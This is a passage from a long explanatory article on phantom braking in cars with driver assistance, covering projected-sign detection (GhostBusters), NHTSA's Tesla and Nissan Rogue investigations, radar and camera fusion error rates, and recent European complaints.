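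The danger to the car behind depends on how closely it follows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 77 km/h, one second, or 21 metres, apart. The first car brakes at 8 m/s², and the second brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The second car hits the first about 2.5 seconds after the first began braking, while travelling 43 km/h faster. The police held the L9's owner fully responsible for the real crash, according to Wu, even though Li Auto attributed the braking to its own system.

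### Four separate checks

Detectors are prone to such errors because their training images usually contain real vehicles, people and signs, with no projected ones marked as false. Nassi and colleagues responded with GhostBusters, a program that examines a road sign after the detector has found it. Four small neural networks each check one property:

- The light network receives only the brightness of the sign, because a projected sign often gives off more light than a real one.
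- The surface network looks for textures that don't belong on a sign, such as bricks or leaves.
- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign would normally be there.
- The depth network examines how parts of the image move between frames. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones as the car advances, while a picture on a wall moves with the wall.

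A fifth network combines their results into a single decision. Keeping the networks separate stops the program from relying on whichever property is easiest to learn. A network trained on everything at once might use only brightness, and would then accept as real any projection dim enough to look normal.

An early version with three networks reportedly caught 97.6% of phantoms and mislabelled 2% of real objects. The published version with four networks caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real signs in the test. It also gives a figure of 97.6%, but for a single network trained for comparison, which also rejected no real signs.

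The researchers chose the decision threshold so that the system would reject no real signs, which makes that result less impressive than it looks. The test set had 5,108 images of real and projected signs. If half showed real signs, rejecting none would still be compatible with a true rejection rate of about one in 850. The real signs came from night drives in a city, and the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces. By day, sunlight or the shadow of a tree could cause the light network to misclassify a real sign.

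GhostBusters would probably not have prevented the other errors described here. A shaded 25 mph sign is a real sign in its proper place, so the program should accept it, and the detector would still read it as 35 mph. The billboard in China presumably had ordinary lighting and a smooth surface, so only context and depth could reveal the error. The researchers also trained the program on signs, so its scores don't show how well it would recognise a pictured van or a projected pedestrian.

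### If the check rejects real objects

Even a 2% rejection rate matters because a car meets far more real objects than phantoms. If a car detects 600 separate signs, vehicles and people in an hour of city driving, the early version would reject 12 of them, while the driver might never meet a projected one. When Threatpost reported on the experiments, the researchers knew of no phantom attack outside their own tests.

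For emergency braking, the same rate means ignoring one real emergency in 50. In every million seconds of driving, the braking system in the earlier example braked needlessly ten times and for a real emergency once. Over 50 million seconds, or about 14,000 hours, that makes 500 false alarms and 50 emergencies. If every false alarm came from a phantom, the check would prevent 488 needless brakings and miss one emergency. In ordinary traffic the benefit would be smaller, because phantom braking has many possible causes besides pictures. Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on how often needless braking causes a crash and how severe the missed collision would be.

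Checking several frames can reduce the errors, but only if the errors in different frames are independent. If they are, and the program rejects an object when at least three of five frames look false, a 2% error rate per frame falls to about one in 13,000. But a real object in a strange place has the same strange surroundings in every frame, so in the worst case all five checks fail together and the rate stays at 2%.

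Context is especially likely to cause such repeated errors. The context network learned from images of places with and without signs, so it measures how usual a location is for a sign. This helps it reject a speed limit projected onto a tree. But a worker at a roadside repair may hold a real stop sign in the middle of a lane, and a crash may leave a real sign lying against a wall. Suppose the light, surface and depth of the worker's sign together favour a real object by 20 to 1, while its position favours a phantom by 50 to 1. If the final network weighted these odds equally, the combined odds would favour a phantom by 2.5 to 1, and it would reject the sign.

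The same problem would arise if developers extended the check to vehicles and people. Lorries almost never lie on their sides across motorways, and people almost never sleep on roads, but when they do, they are real obstacles and their unusual position makes them more dangerous. A safer design could respond to unusual context by gathering more evidence from other sensors or by starting to brake lightly, and cancel the response only when depth measurements also show that nothing is there.

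## Unexpected braking in Teslas without radar, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America and based their driver assistance on cameras alone. If the camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car has no radar data to check against. Electrek reported that complaints of phantom braking increased after the change. NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026 without naming a cause.

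### Tesla's reasons for removing radar

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, still favoured cameras alone after the investigation began, according to FenderBender's *Tesla investigated over phantom braking* (2022). He is usually said to have argued that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, adding more error than useful information to what the cameras already supplied. For example, radar has difficulty telling an overhead bridge from a vehicle.

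Whether radar does more harm than good depends largely on how the software combines the sensors' readings. Suppose that at 100,000 overpasses the camera system falsely reports an obstacle 20 times and the radar 50 times, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle would brake falsely about 70 times, while one that brakes only when both do would brake falsely about once in 10 million overpasses.

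However, requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes makes misses more common. If the camera system misses one stopped car in 100 and the radar misses five in 100, the car would fail to brake for about six in 100. If either sensor alone could trigger braking, the car would fail to brake for only one in 2,000.

Musk's argument is therefore strongest for software that gives radar too much weight, and weakest for shadows, which return no radar echo. Cars with radar also brake for no reason, so the lack of radar cannot explain every case of phantom braking.

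### From 354 complaints to 25,900 reports

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the investigation, counts 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers using cruise control or other assistance at highway speeds described sudden braking that seemed random and often recurred within a single drive. NHTSA knew of no crashes. The document doesn't mention shadows or radar, although according to FenderBender, the agency noted that complaints rose as Tesla moved to cameras alone.

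NHTSA first estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars, but the final figure was 695,000. Both cover the same models and model years, so the increase probably reflects cars built after February 2022 and a more exact count.

The number of complaints to NHTSA grew fastest in early 2022:

| Date | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022, investigation opens | 354 (314 in the closing document) |
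| 4 May 2022, first letter to Tesla | 758 |
| 29 June 2026, investigation closes | 1,182 |

NHTSA does not explain why it has two figures for February 2022. It probably excluded some complaints after opening the investigation, because its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) omits some that were listed at the opening.

Tesla received far more reports than NHTSA did. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 25,731 reports to Tesla and 1,182 complaints to the agency. NHTSA removed duplicates, which reduced the total from 26,913 to 25,900, so 1,013 reports appear in both counts and only 169 of the complaints to NHTSA were missing from Tesla's records.

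The same document gives a count of 3,547 different cars, based on vehicle identification numbers. NHTSA does not specify which reports this count covers. If it covers all 25,900, these cars averaged about seven reports each and made up 0.5% of the 695,000. None of these figures is a count of braking events, because many drivers never file a report and one report may describe several events.

### Why NHTSA closed the investigation

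NHTSA describes a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, which is a deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s². Losing 20 mph in one second would amount to emergency braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

Such an event need not cause a crash, but much depends on the driver. If the driver behind reacts after a delay and then brakes in the same way, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 metres. A car following one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres, which is enough. But if the first car brakes to a halt from 70 mph, the second car would need a gap of 47 metres, so it would hit the first.

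NHTSA closed the investigation because of this low demonstrated hazard and because reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the same two reasons. NHTSA required no action from Tesla, but said that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking, in February and March 2022. They may have helped, but the fall in reports is weak evidence that they solved the problem. The number of complaints to NHTSA more than doubled between mid-February and early May, although some of the later complaints may have described earlier events. Reports can also fall because press coverage ends, later updates change the software, or owners stop using the function. In 2022, NHTSA asked Tesla how far each car had driven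 with the system on, which would have let it calculate a rate per mile, but the closing document gives no such rate.

The closing document also treats the defect as separate from automatic emergency braking, although both of NHTSA's letters to Tesla had included unnecessary emergency braking. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11483916* (2022), for example, the owner of a 2021 Model 3 describes an emergency alert and full braking on an empty motorway. The car was running software released after both updates. Such an event seems to fall outside the final definition of the defect, even if a false detection caused it.

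### What NHTSA found out about causes

In its closing document, NHTSA writes that many complaints described braking on faster roads "in sunny conditions with shadows on the roadway". It also writes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

The statement about shadows summarises what drivers reported, and the one about radar describes two things that happened around the same time, so neither establishes a cause. NHTSA also notes that complaints rose around a 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. Publicity can lead owners to report events they would otherwise have ignored. The steepest rise came in winter, when a low sun casts long shadows, but publicity was also heavy then, so it isn't possible to tell from the timing whether shadows or publicity explains the rise.

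The missing radar does not fully explain the pattern either. According to Electrek, owners of older cars also reported more phantom braking. Tesla may have disabled the radar in some of these cars through software, as the owner of the 2021 Model 3 said it did in his, but other software changes could also be responsible.

To investigate the causes, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla in its first letter how the company had tested its cars' response to metal bridges, shadow patterns and glare on the horizon. For each reported event, it requested any video, the change in speed and the target the system had detected. It also asked Tesla to explain every condition that could lead to unnecessary braking.

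In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA again asked for the detected targets. The letter also mentions 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns" in "Investigation #3". This was probably one of Tesla's internal investigations, because the question followed up on an earlier request for the company's own analyses. The clips are good evidence that the cars sometimes slowed when they didn't need to. But for these clips, NHTSA asked only about speed, duration and deceleration, which show how severe the braking was but not what triggered it.

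Tesla had records that might show what triggered the braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024) gave the company more time to respond, partly because it had to review incident telemetry (data that cars record and send to the manufacturer) by hand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's response secret permanently. It argued that they revealed how Tesla's software works and what data its cars record, which would help competitors. Outside researchers therefore can't check the complaints against the cars' data.

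### What owners' reports can show

Some owners specifically mention shadows. The driver in the Bourne complaint blamed the shadows of a bridge's girders. Another owner reported that twice in one day, a Tesla reacted as if it were about to collide when it came close to a lorry's shadow on a motorway. The lorry itself is another possible cause, because the car was also close to it each time. Passing the lorry at the same distance on its sunny side would help show whether the shadow or the lorry was responsible.

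Torque News' *My Rented 2023 Tesla Model Y Had Just Passed Below the Shadows* describes a rented car that failed to recognise a slowing vehicle after passing through the shadows of overpasses. This would be a missed detection rather than a false alarm. The article also describes a Tesla that steered around either the shadow of power lines or a bicycle-lane marking. The person who posted the video could not tell which, and the car did not do it again in the same place. The article suggests that shadows confuse the software, but it has no data from either car.

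Other complaints don't involve shadows. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11450616* describes a car that braked mostly for large oncoming vehicles on two-lane roads, even though those vehicles stayed in their own lane. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11481352*, the owner describes the car braking on hill crests when a lorry was 12 to 15 seconds ahead (about 380 to 470 metres at 70 mph). The owner suspected that the hills made the car misjudge the distance.

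A single complaint can also involve several possible causes. The 2021 Model 3 that braked on the motorway was going over a crest on a sunny day at 98°F (37°C), with mirages on the road. Mirages appear when hot air bends light from the sky towards the viewer, so a dry road seems to have bright, wet patches. The owner blamed the loss of radar, but the crest, the mirages or a combination of all three could also explain the braking.

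Even thousands of complaints could not show that shadows make braking more likely, because nobody counts the shadows that cars pass without braking. Suppose that a fleet drives along a million short stretches of road and brakes falsely 100 times, 60 of them at shadows. The table shows two possibilities:

| | Stretches with shadows | False braking there | Stretches without shadows | False braking there |
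|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows common | 600,000 | 60 (1 in 10,000) | 400,000 | 40 (1 in 10,000) |
| Shadows less common | 200,000 | 60 (1 in 3,333) | 800,000 | 40 (1 in 20,000) |

In both cases, 60% of the complaints would mention a shadow, so the complaints alone can't show whether shadows make no difference, as in the first case, or make false braking six times as likely, as in the second.

Drivers also tend to blame causes they can see. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road may notice a shadow, but has no way to notice a wrong distance estimate or an outdated speed limit in the car's map.

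Reports are more useful when the braking recurs in one place. The owner in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11604996* identified two intersections where the problem kept happening. Tesla checked the car remotely, found no faults and reminded the owner that the system may brake unnecessarily. Such a check can rule out broken parts but not detection errors on good images. Driving through the same intersections at different times of day and under cloud would better test whether light affects the braking.

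### The crash in the Yerba Buena tunnel

On 24 November 2022, a 2021 Tesla Model S slowed sharply in the Yerba Buena tunnel on the San Francisco Bay Bridge. The car behind hit it, and the resulting eight-vehicle crash injured nine people, including a two-year-old child. PE22002 did not cover the Model S, so the crash does not contradict NHTSA's statement that it found no collisions.

The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package, and that it had malfunctioned, according to Claims Journal (2022). He said the car had been travelling at about 55 mph, then moved into the far-left lane inside the tunnel and slowed to about 20 mph before the impact. Surveillance video obtained by The Intercept shows the car changing lanes and braking abruptly. According to the police report, the car signalled left, moved over and slowed to a stop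 directly in front of the second vehicle. The police considered this an unsafe lane change but could not determine whether Full Self-Driving had been on.

Federal data later confirmed part of the driver's account. McFarland, in *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals*, reports that a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and that the car had slowed to 7 mph. Tesla North's *Tesla San Francisco Pileup* (2023) notes that the data do not specify whether this was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic package. The data also do not show that the system was still on when the car braked. At 55 mph, a car travels about 740 metres in 30 seconds, several times the length of the tunnel.

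Neither the police nor NHTSA has published evidence that the tunnel's lighting caused the braking. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 434* mentions the tunnel, but the description contains only the driver's allegation that the software braked unexpectedly.

A brief exposure error at the tunnel entrance is unlikely to have been the only cause of the braking, for two reasons. Eastbound traffic approaches the tunnel on the lower deck of the bridge, where the upper deck shades the road, so the light changes less than it would on an open road. The braking also lasted longer than auto-exposure usually takes to adjust. Slowing from 55 to 7 mph takes 2.7 seconds even at 8 m/s², while the exposure may settle in less than half a second. Longer braking could result if the detector repeatedly misclassified a lamp, a reflection or a dark patch as an obstacle, but there is no public evidence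 that this happened.

For *Tesla full self-driving system put to the test after Bay Bridge crash*, the television station KTVU tried to reproduce the event by having the co-founder of a Tesla owners' group drive a Model 3 through the tunnel with Full Self-Driving on, in the same lane and similar traffic. The car did not brake unexpectedly. This is very weak evidence that the software was not at fault, because even a system that braked falsely on half of its trips would have a 50% chance of completing a single trip normally.

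In the test, the car slowed when the driver ignored warnings to pay attention and the system counted down to switching itself off. KTVU thought this could be dangerous in traffic. The braking on the Bay Bridge might have had the same cause if the driver had ignored similar warnings. The software could also have made a poor decision about the lane change, or the driver could have braked himself. MotorTrend's testing director, Eric Tingwall, thought the driver had obviously not been responsive. That would explain why he did not press the accelerator, which the drivers in PE22002 usually did, but not necessarily why the car began to slow.

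Two later crashes show how dangerous it is for a car to stop completely on a freeway. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, Teslas with driver assistance on had stopped on freeways at night in October 2025 before other vehicles hit them. Lambert (2026) reports in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* that one crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, and the other in Florida. The public crash reports omit the descriptions of events, and why the cars stopped is unknown. Shadows cast by the sun cannot have been the cause at night, but headlamps or streetlights could have misled the cameras.

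### How to establish that lighting caused an event

An investigator would first need the least processed images available from the seconds before the braking, along with their exposure time and gain. These would show whether there was a shadow and whether any part of the image was saturated or too dark. Such images would also help explain missed obstacles, which are part of NHTSA's separate investigation (EA26002) of Full Self-Driving in glare and other poor visibility. Compressed dashcam video is less useful because its pixel values may differ from those the detector received.

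The detector's output would then show whether the system braked for an obstacle. A useful log would contain each detected object's position, label, score and estimated distance, and the reason for the brake command. For example, the detector might draw a "vehicle" box whose lower edge follows the near edge of an overpass's shadow. The box's score might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 within a second, with the car braking just after the score passes a threshold of 0.6. This would link the braking to something at the shadow's position.

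A seam in the asphalt or the bridge itself could still have triggered the detection instead of the shadow. To separate these possibilities, an investigator can run the same version of the software on the recorded images, first unchanged and then with one feature altered at a time. For example, if the shaded area receives a tenth of the light, multiplying its pixel values by about ten, with slightly different factors for red, green and blue, removes most of the shadow but keeps the road surface in the image.

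The results might look like this:

| Images in the replay | Score of the false vehicle | Brakes at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | Yes |
| Shadow at half strength | 0.52 | No |
| Shadow removed | 0.12 | No |
| Bridge removed, shadow kept | 0.68 | Yes |
| Another patch of road brightened, shadow kept | 0.69 | Yes |

These scores would be strong evidence that the car would not have braked without the shadow. The last two rows make it unlikely that the bridge or the editing itself explains the difference. The investigator could also add the shadow to images of the same road under cloud, and the evidence would be stronger if the false vehicle appeared there too.

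A replay cannot recover detail already lost to noise or saturation, which is a particular problem in tunnels. To test whether a different exposure would have prevented an error at a tunnel exit, investigators would have to simulate the exit or film it again with a camera that has a wider dynamic range.

Drivers can gather further evidence without access to Tesla's software by repeating the same drive in sun and under cloud. Suppose a car brakes at one of the two intersections on 9 of 30 sunny drives but on none of 30 cloudy ones. If light made no difference, the chance of all nine events falling on sunny drives would be about 1 in 1,000. The drivers would have to keep the speed, traffic and software version as similar as possible. To find out how often shadows cause braking across the fleet, Tesla would also have to count the shadows its cars passed without braking.

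For the Bay Bridge crash, the car's log might be enough to explain much of the braking without a replay. The pedal data would show whether the driver braked, and the record of warnings would show whether the system slowed because he had stopped responding. If neither explained the braking, the detector's output would show whether the system had reported an obstacle in the tunnel. Investigators would only need to test whether the false obstacle disappeared under different lighting if the system had reported one.

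## False emergency braking in cars that combine radar and camera

Cars with radar still sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, often at bridges, where a camera is also likely to record a hard-edged shadow. A shadow returns no radar echo, so adding radar to a camera could help prevent braking at shadows, but how much it helps depends on what makes each sensor fail and whether both can fail in the same place.

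### The Nissan Rogue inquiry

The Nissan Rogue, an SUV, is one of the better documented cases. In its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019), the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate Rogues of model years 2017 and 2018. The group had found 87 complaints of emergency braking with nothing in the car's path. An owner in Michigan wrote that the car had braked twice on a road that passes under a bridge. Others reported complete stops at a level crossing and at a driveway with a metal surface. One Rogue slowed from 65 to 45 mph on an interstate with a lorry directly behind it.

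In September 2019, NHTSA granted the petition and opened investigation PE19-010, which covered 553,860 cars. By then, NHTSA and Nissan had received a combined 843 complaints. Fourteen alleged a crash, and five alleged an injury such as whiplash or bruising. In its later investigation of Teslas without radar, NHTSA identified no collisions.

In its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), Nissan told dealers that cars could brake falsely because the radar and driver-assistance software could misread certain railway crossings and metal overpasses as obstacles. The remedy was new software, normally without new parts. In its *Response to PE19-010* (2020), Nissan added that every incident it had investigated was specific to a location, and that it had used the features of those places to improve the system. It reported far fewer complaints about cars with the new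 software.

Nissan's account is better evidence than an owner's guess, because engineers can return to a bridge and retest the car there. But it still comes from the manufacturer, which submitted its test results to NHTSA in confidence. NHTSA's opening documents list the cause among the questions to investigate and contain no finding on it. Nissan's account also doesn't explain some of the complaints. The Center for Auto Safety noted that many of the incidents happened on open roads with no obstacle in sight, and that in some the car was going up or down a slope.

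Nissan's figures, which run to March 2020, allow a comparison with the Sentra, a saloon that NHTSA had asked about for this purpose:

| Model | Cars made for the US | Complaints to Nissan | Complaints per 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, 2017–2020 | 899,592 | 1,093 | 12.1 |
| Rogue Sport, 2017–2020 | 196,029 | 97 | 4.9 |
| Sentra, 2018–2019 | 408,155 | 43 | 1.1 |

The Rogue's rate was more than eleven times the Sentra's, which suggests that automatic emergency braking does not have to cause false braking on this scale. Part of the difference may come from publicity, because Nissan had written to Rogue owners about the software update.

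It is unclear how many crashes the braking caused. Nissan counted 30 separate incidents in which someone alleged a minor collision. It inspected 11 of the cars and concluded that emergency braking might have played a part in four. Nissan argued that the risk was limited because the system brakes less forcefully above 25 mph and releases the brakes once it no longer detects a target. That would fit the Rogue that slowed to 45 mph, but an owner in Florida reported a complete stop from about 50 mph.

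By June 2020, 56% of the owners in the campaign had received the new software. Nissan's 2021 repair bulletin, *False Activation of AEB, FEB, or FCW*, covers Rogues up to model year 2020, so the company was evidently still preparing dealers for such complaints in newer cars.

Drivers of 14 Nissan models also sued, alleging false braking at low overpasses, in parking garages and at railway crossings (Carrier Management, 2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *Nissan Sheds Class Status in Brake System Defect Suit on Appeal* (2024), the trial court accepted that all the claims stemmed from a single radar problem, but an appeals court ruled that the drivers could not sue as groups. *Appeals court finds a district court shouldn't have certified* quotes one of the reasons, that software updates had fixed the alleged flaws in some of the cars. The ruling doesn't establish what made any of the cars brake.

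The Rogue is a weak test of combined sensors because Nissan's documents do not mention a camera, although the owner in Michigan blamed a "front camera system". In a description quoted in The Brake Report's *Nissan Rogue Receives 1400 AEB Complaints*, Nissan says the system uses radar to monitor the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its campaign reprogrammed only the radar and the driver-assistance software. The case is therefore good evidence that radar can cause false braking at bridges, but it gives little indication of whether a camera would have prevented it.

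### Why radar has difficulty with bridges and tunnels

An ordinary automotive radar has several antennas side by side and compares the echoes they receive to work out whether an object is to the left or right. It has few or no antennas stacked vertically, so it measures height poorly.

Suppose the radar is 0.5 m above the road and its beam reaches 5° above the horizontal. A bridge with 5 m of clearance is 4.5 m higher than the radar, so it stays in the beam until the car is 51 m away. After that its echo fades, while the echo of a stopped lorry keeps getting stronger. But at 25 m/s the car needs 39 m to stop even with hard braking, which leaves the system 12 m, or half a second, to tell the bridge from a lorry. If the road climbs and then levels out before the bridge, the car points more directly at the bridge and the echo lasts longer. This could explain some of the complaints about braking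 on slopes, though the petition contains no measurements to confirm it.

At a distance of 20 m, the rails of a level crossing are only 1.4° below the radar's horizontal, well inside the beam, and their metal returns a strong echo. If the radar does not measure height, the software has little basis for telling a rail from a bumper. Rails are easy to distinguish in a camera image because they appear as flat lines across the road.

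Tunnel walls cause two further problems. First, a wall can be straight ahead of the car. In a bend with a radius of 300 m, a car whose lane is 3 m from the outer wall points at a spot on that wall 43 m away, although the lane curves safely past it. Second, walls reflect radio waves like a mirror. If a lorry is in the next lane, part of its echo can reach the radar by way of the wall and seem to come from a second lorry behind the wall. In a straight tunnel, software can discard this second lorry because nothing can drive there. In a bend, the false position may be straight ahead, and the software needs to know the shape of the tunnel to reject it.

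Radar measures speed very well, but speed doesn't distinguish one stationary object from another. To a car travelling at 25 m/s, a bridge, a road sign and a stopped lorry all approach at 25 m/s. To keep the car from braking at every bridge, engineers often make the software ignore or give less weight to echoes from objects that it has never detected moving. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also cause the software to miss a lorry that broke down before the car came within range. The system then depends on the camera, and if the lorry is just inside a tunnel, that part of the image may be black.

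Newer radars with antennas in both rows and columns can measure an object's vertical angle to within a degree or two. At 100 m, the bridge in the example is 2.6° above the horizontal and a stopped car is almost level with the radar, so these radars could distinguish them with plenty of room left to brake.

Lidar measures height much more finely. If its laser beams are 0.1° apart, they land about 10 cm apart on an object 60 m away, so the data show the open space under the bridge directly. But black paint reflects little of the laser's light, so lidar can detect a dark car only at a shorter distance. A wet road reflects most of the pulse away from the sensor, while spray and exhaust fumes can reflect enough light back to look solid. Low sun shining into the receiver adds noise, for example at a west-facing tunnel exit in the evening. The software also has to use the measurement, which it may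 have failed to do in the Li Auto that braked for vans on a billboard.

### Three ways to combine the data

Raw-data fusion combines the sensors' measurements before the software looks for objects. For example, a program can attach a lidar distance to each part of the camera image, so that the detector receives the dark band under the overpass along with evidence that the band is flat. This keeps the most information, but the sensors must be aligned exactly. If a minor bump turns one of them by 1°, its measurements 60 m ahead are off by about a metre, which could make a roadside post appear to be in the lane.

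In feature fusion, a separate network processes each sensor's data. Each network typically produces an overhead map of the area ahead, with numbers in every cell that describe what might be there, and another network merges the maps. The merging network can learn to rely less on the camera when the image is almost white, but only if the training data contain enough such images, and tunnel exits make up a tiny share of most drives.

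The oldest method is fusion of finished detections, in which each sensor has its own detector and a final program compares the two lists of objects. Engineers can test each sensor separately, and after an incident an investigator can check which of them reported an obstacle. But each detector passes on only what exceeds its own threshold. Suppose the camera's evidence and the radar's evidence each favour a van in a tunnel mouth by 10 to 1, and each detector reports only objects favoured by at least 50 to 1. Neither detector reports the van, even though the two pieces of evidence, if independent, would together favour it by 100 to 1, more than enough to brake.

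When the two lists disagree, the final program needs a rule. The table shows what happens with illustrative error rates if the sensors' errors are independent:

| Rule for braking | False alarms on a clear road | Misses of a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.1% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 0.001% | 5.95% |
| Either is enough | 1.099% | 0.05% |

If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, a false alarm requires two errors at once, so the false-alarm rates multiply to 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001%. Both sensors must then also detect a real obstacle, which happens in 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of cases. If either sensor alone can trigger braking, the miss rates multiply instead, and the car misses 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of real obstacles.

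Neither combined rule is acceptable on its own for hard braking. A car could instead sound a warning when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when both do.

### When one bridge misleads both sensors

These calculations fail if the same thing causes both errors. An overpass on a sunny day can give the camera a dark band with sharp edges and the radar a strong echo from a stationary object.

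Suppose that 1% of the clear scenes contain such an overpass, and that there the camera system gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the radar 50% of the time. Suppose also that in all other scenes their rates are about 0.05% and 0.5%. Averaged over all scenes, the camera's rate is still 0.1% and the radar's 1%, exactly as in the table. But the rate at which both are wrong together is now

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025%

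This is 25 times the rate in the table. In 100,000 clear scenes, a car that requires both sensors to agree brakes needlessly 25 times instead of once, nearly always at an overpass. An engineer who multiplied the sensors' average error rates would miss this, because finding it requires counting how often both sensors err at the same place.

A narrow correction can also prevent much of the needless braking. In this example, if new software lowered the radar's rate at these overpasses from 50% to 5%, needless braking would fall from 25 times to about three, even if the radar performed no better anywhere else. Nissan's update took this approach, concentrating on particular types of crossing and overpass.

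The same situation can also make both sensors miss an obstacle. Suppose 1% of real obstacles are vehicles stopped in tunnel mouths, where the camera misses 40% because the image is too dark and the radar software discards 60% because they are stationary. If the overall miss rates stay at 1% and 5%, both sensors now miss about 0.27% of all obstacles, five times the 0.05% in the table. Accepting either sensor's report therefore gives the least protection in tunnel mouths, where the camera misses the largest share of obstacles.

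Comparing the position of the camera's obstacle with that of the radar's echo can rule out some false matches. The edge of a bridge 5 m above the road casts its shadow 8.7 m away horizontally when the sun is 30° above the horizon, but only 2.9 m away at 60°. If the sun is in line with the road, a program that requires the obstacle and the echo to be within 3 m of each other would reject the match at 30° and accept it at 60°. The same car could then pass under a bridge without braking in the morning and brake there at midday. The owner would see this as purely a camera error, although the car would not have braked without the radar's echo.

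### Complaints in Europe, 2025 and 2026

The European complaints involve many makes, including some whose emergency braking uses both cameras and radar. They began to attract attention after Joanna Peyrache's car stopped on a motorway near Lyon in 2025 and the car behind hit it. In The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, she describes a clear, dry day with no cars ahead or beside her, and says the car stopped in three seconds. Stopping from 120 km/h in that time would require a deceleration of 11 m/s², more than most tyres can manage on a dry road, so it probably took slightly longer, though the braking must still have been very hard.

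The police asked for a technical examination, but the prosecutor's office declined. Peyrache says this was because nobody had died. Without an examination, there is no independent evidence of whether a sensor had signalled an obstacle. Accounts also differ on where the crash happened. Virgilio's *La frenata fantasma si espande a macchia d'olio* places it on the A40 motorway, and Libertatea's *Ce este „frâna fantomă” activată de mașinile cu pilot automat* places it on the A7.

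Peyrache asked other drivers for their experiences and received more than 600 responses. In the National Assembly, Daubié asked the government about the difficulty of proving that a car had braked by itself (*Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*). The transport ministry opened an inquiry and a public consultation. The service that monitors vehicles on the market is investigating, according to *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's online form for reporting needless braking. Drivers have to give the car's make, model and year, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*. Virgilio reports that the ministry has also commissioned an outside body to run tests and question experts and suppliers.

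The form could reveal patterns, such as several models braking under the same bridge. The tests are more useful for establishing a cause, because engineers can change one condition at a time. No official findings had emerged by the summer of 2026. On 1 July, *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reported that the ministry was still investigating possible software or sensor faults. Two months later, *Freinages fantômes* (Breizh-Info, 2026) reported that a drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, had criticised the government's slow response.

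Eleven drivers took legal action at the court in Aix-en-Provence on 29 June 2026. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* describes the case as a group action. The drivers' cars include a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Dacia Bigster, a Peugeot 308, a Citroën C4, a Skoda Kodiaq and a Ford Focus. Virgilio takes this variety as a sign that the fault may lie in parts or software that several manufacturers share. That is possible, but the variety is weak evidence. EU rules have required automatic emergency braking in all new passenger cars since July 2024, so almost any group of drivers with recent cars would own a similar mixture. The same rules could also explain part of the rise in complaints, since needless braking would increase in proportion to the number of cars with the function even if no system got worse.

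Press reports list many possible causes, but they do not connect them to particular incidents:

- Caradisiac's *« Freinages fantômes »* names sharp shadows under bridges, metal signs that disturb the radar, worn or temporary lane markings, and reflections of low sun. It gives no test results or vehicle data. It also claims that such a car can go from 130 km/h to a near stop in a few tenths of a second, which no car's brakes can do.
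- Virgilio mentions bad weather and sensors that minor bumps have knocked out of alignment. Bad weather cannot explain Peyrache's crash on a clear, dry day.
- Libertatea describes cars that brake on a motorway because the camera has read a 70 km/h sign meant only for an exit. In that case the detector reads a real sign correctly, and the error lies in deciding which lane it applies to.

The Belgian motoring club VAB plans to study how often assistance systems intervene and how often they do so wrongly, according to Libertatea. If the club also records correct interventions and distance driven, it could provide the rate of false interventions, which is missing from the American and French complaint figures.

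### The car that stopped near a tunnel

According to Infostart's summary of an account by the Hungarian transport institute KTI, a car in the inner lane of a European motorway braked to a standstill for no apparent reason as it approached a tunnel. The tunnel may have played a part. The driver behind had only recently passed the driving test, and their car's automatic emergency braking prevented a collision.

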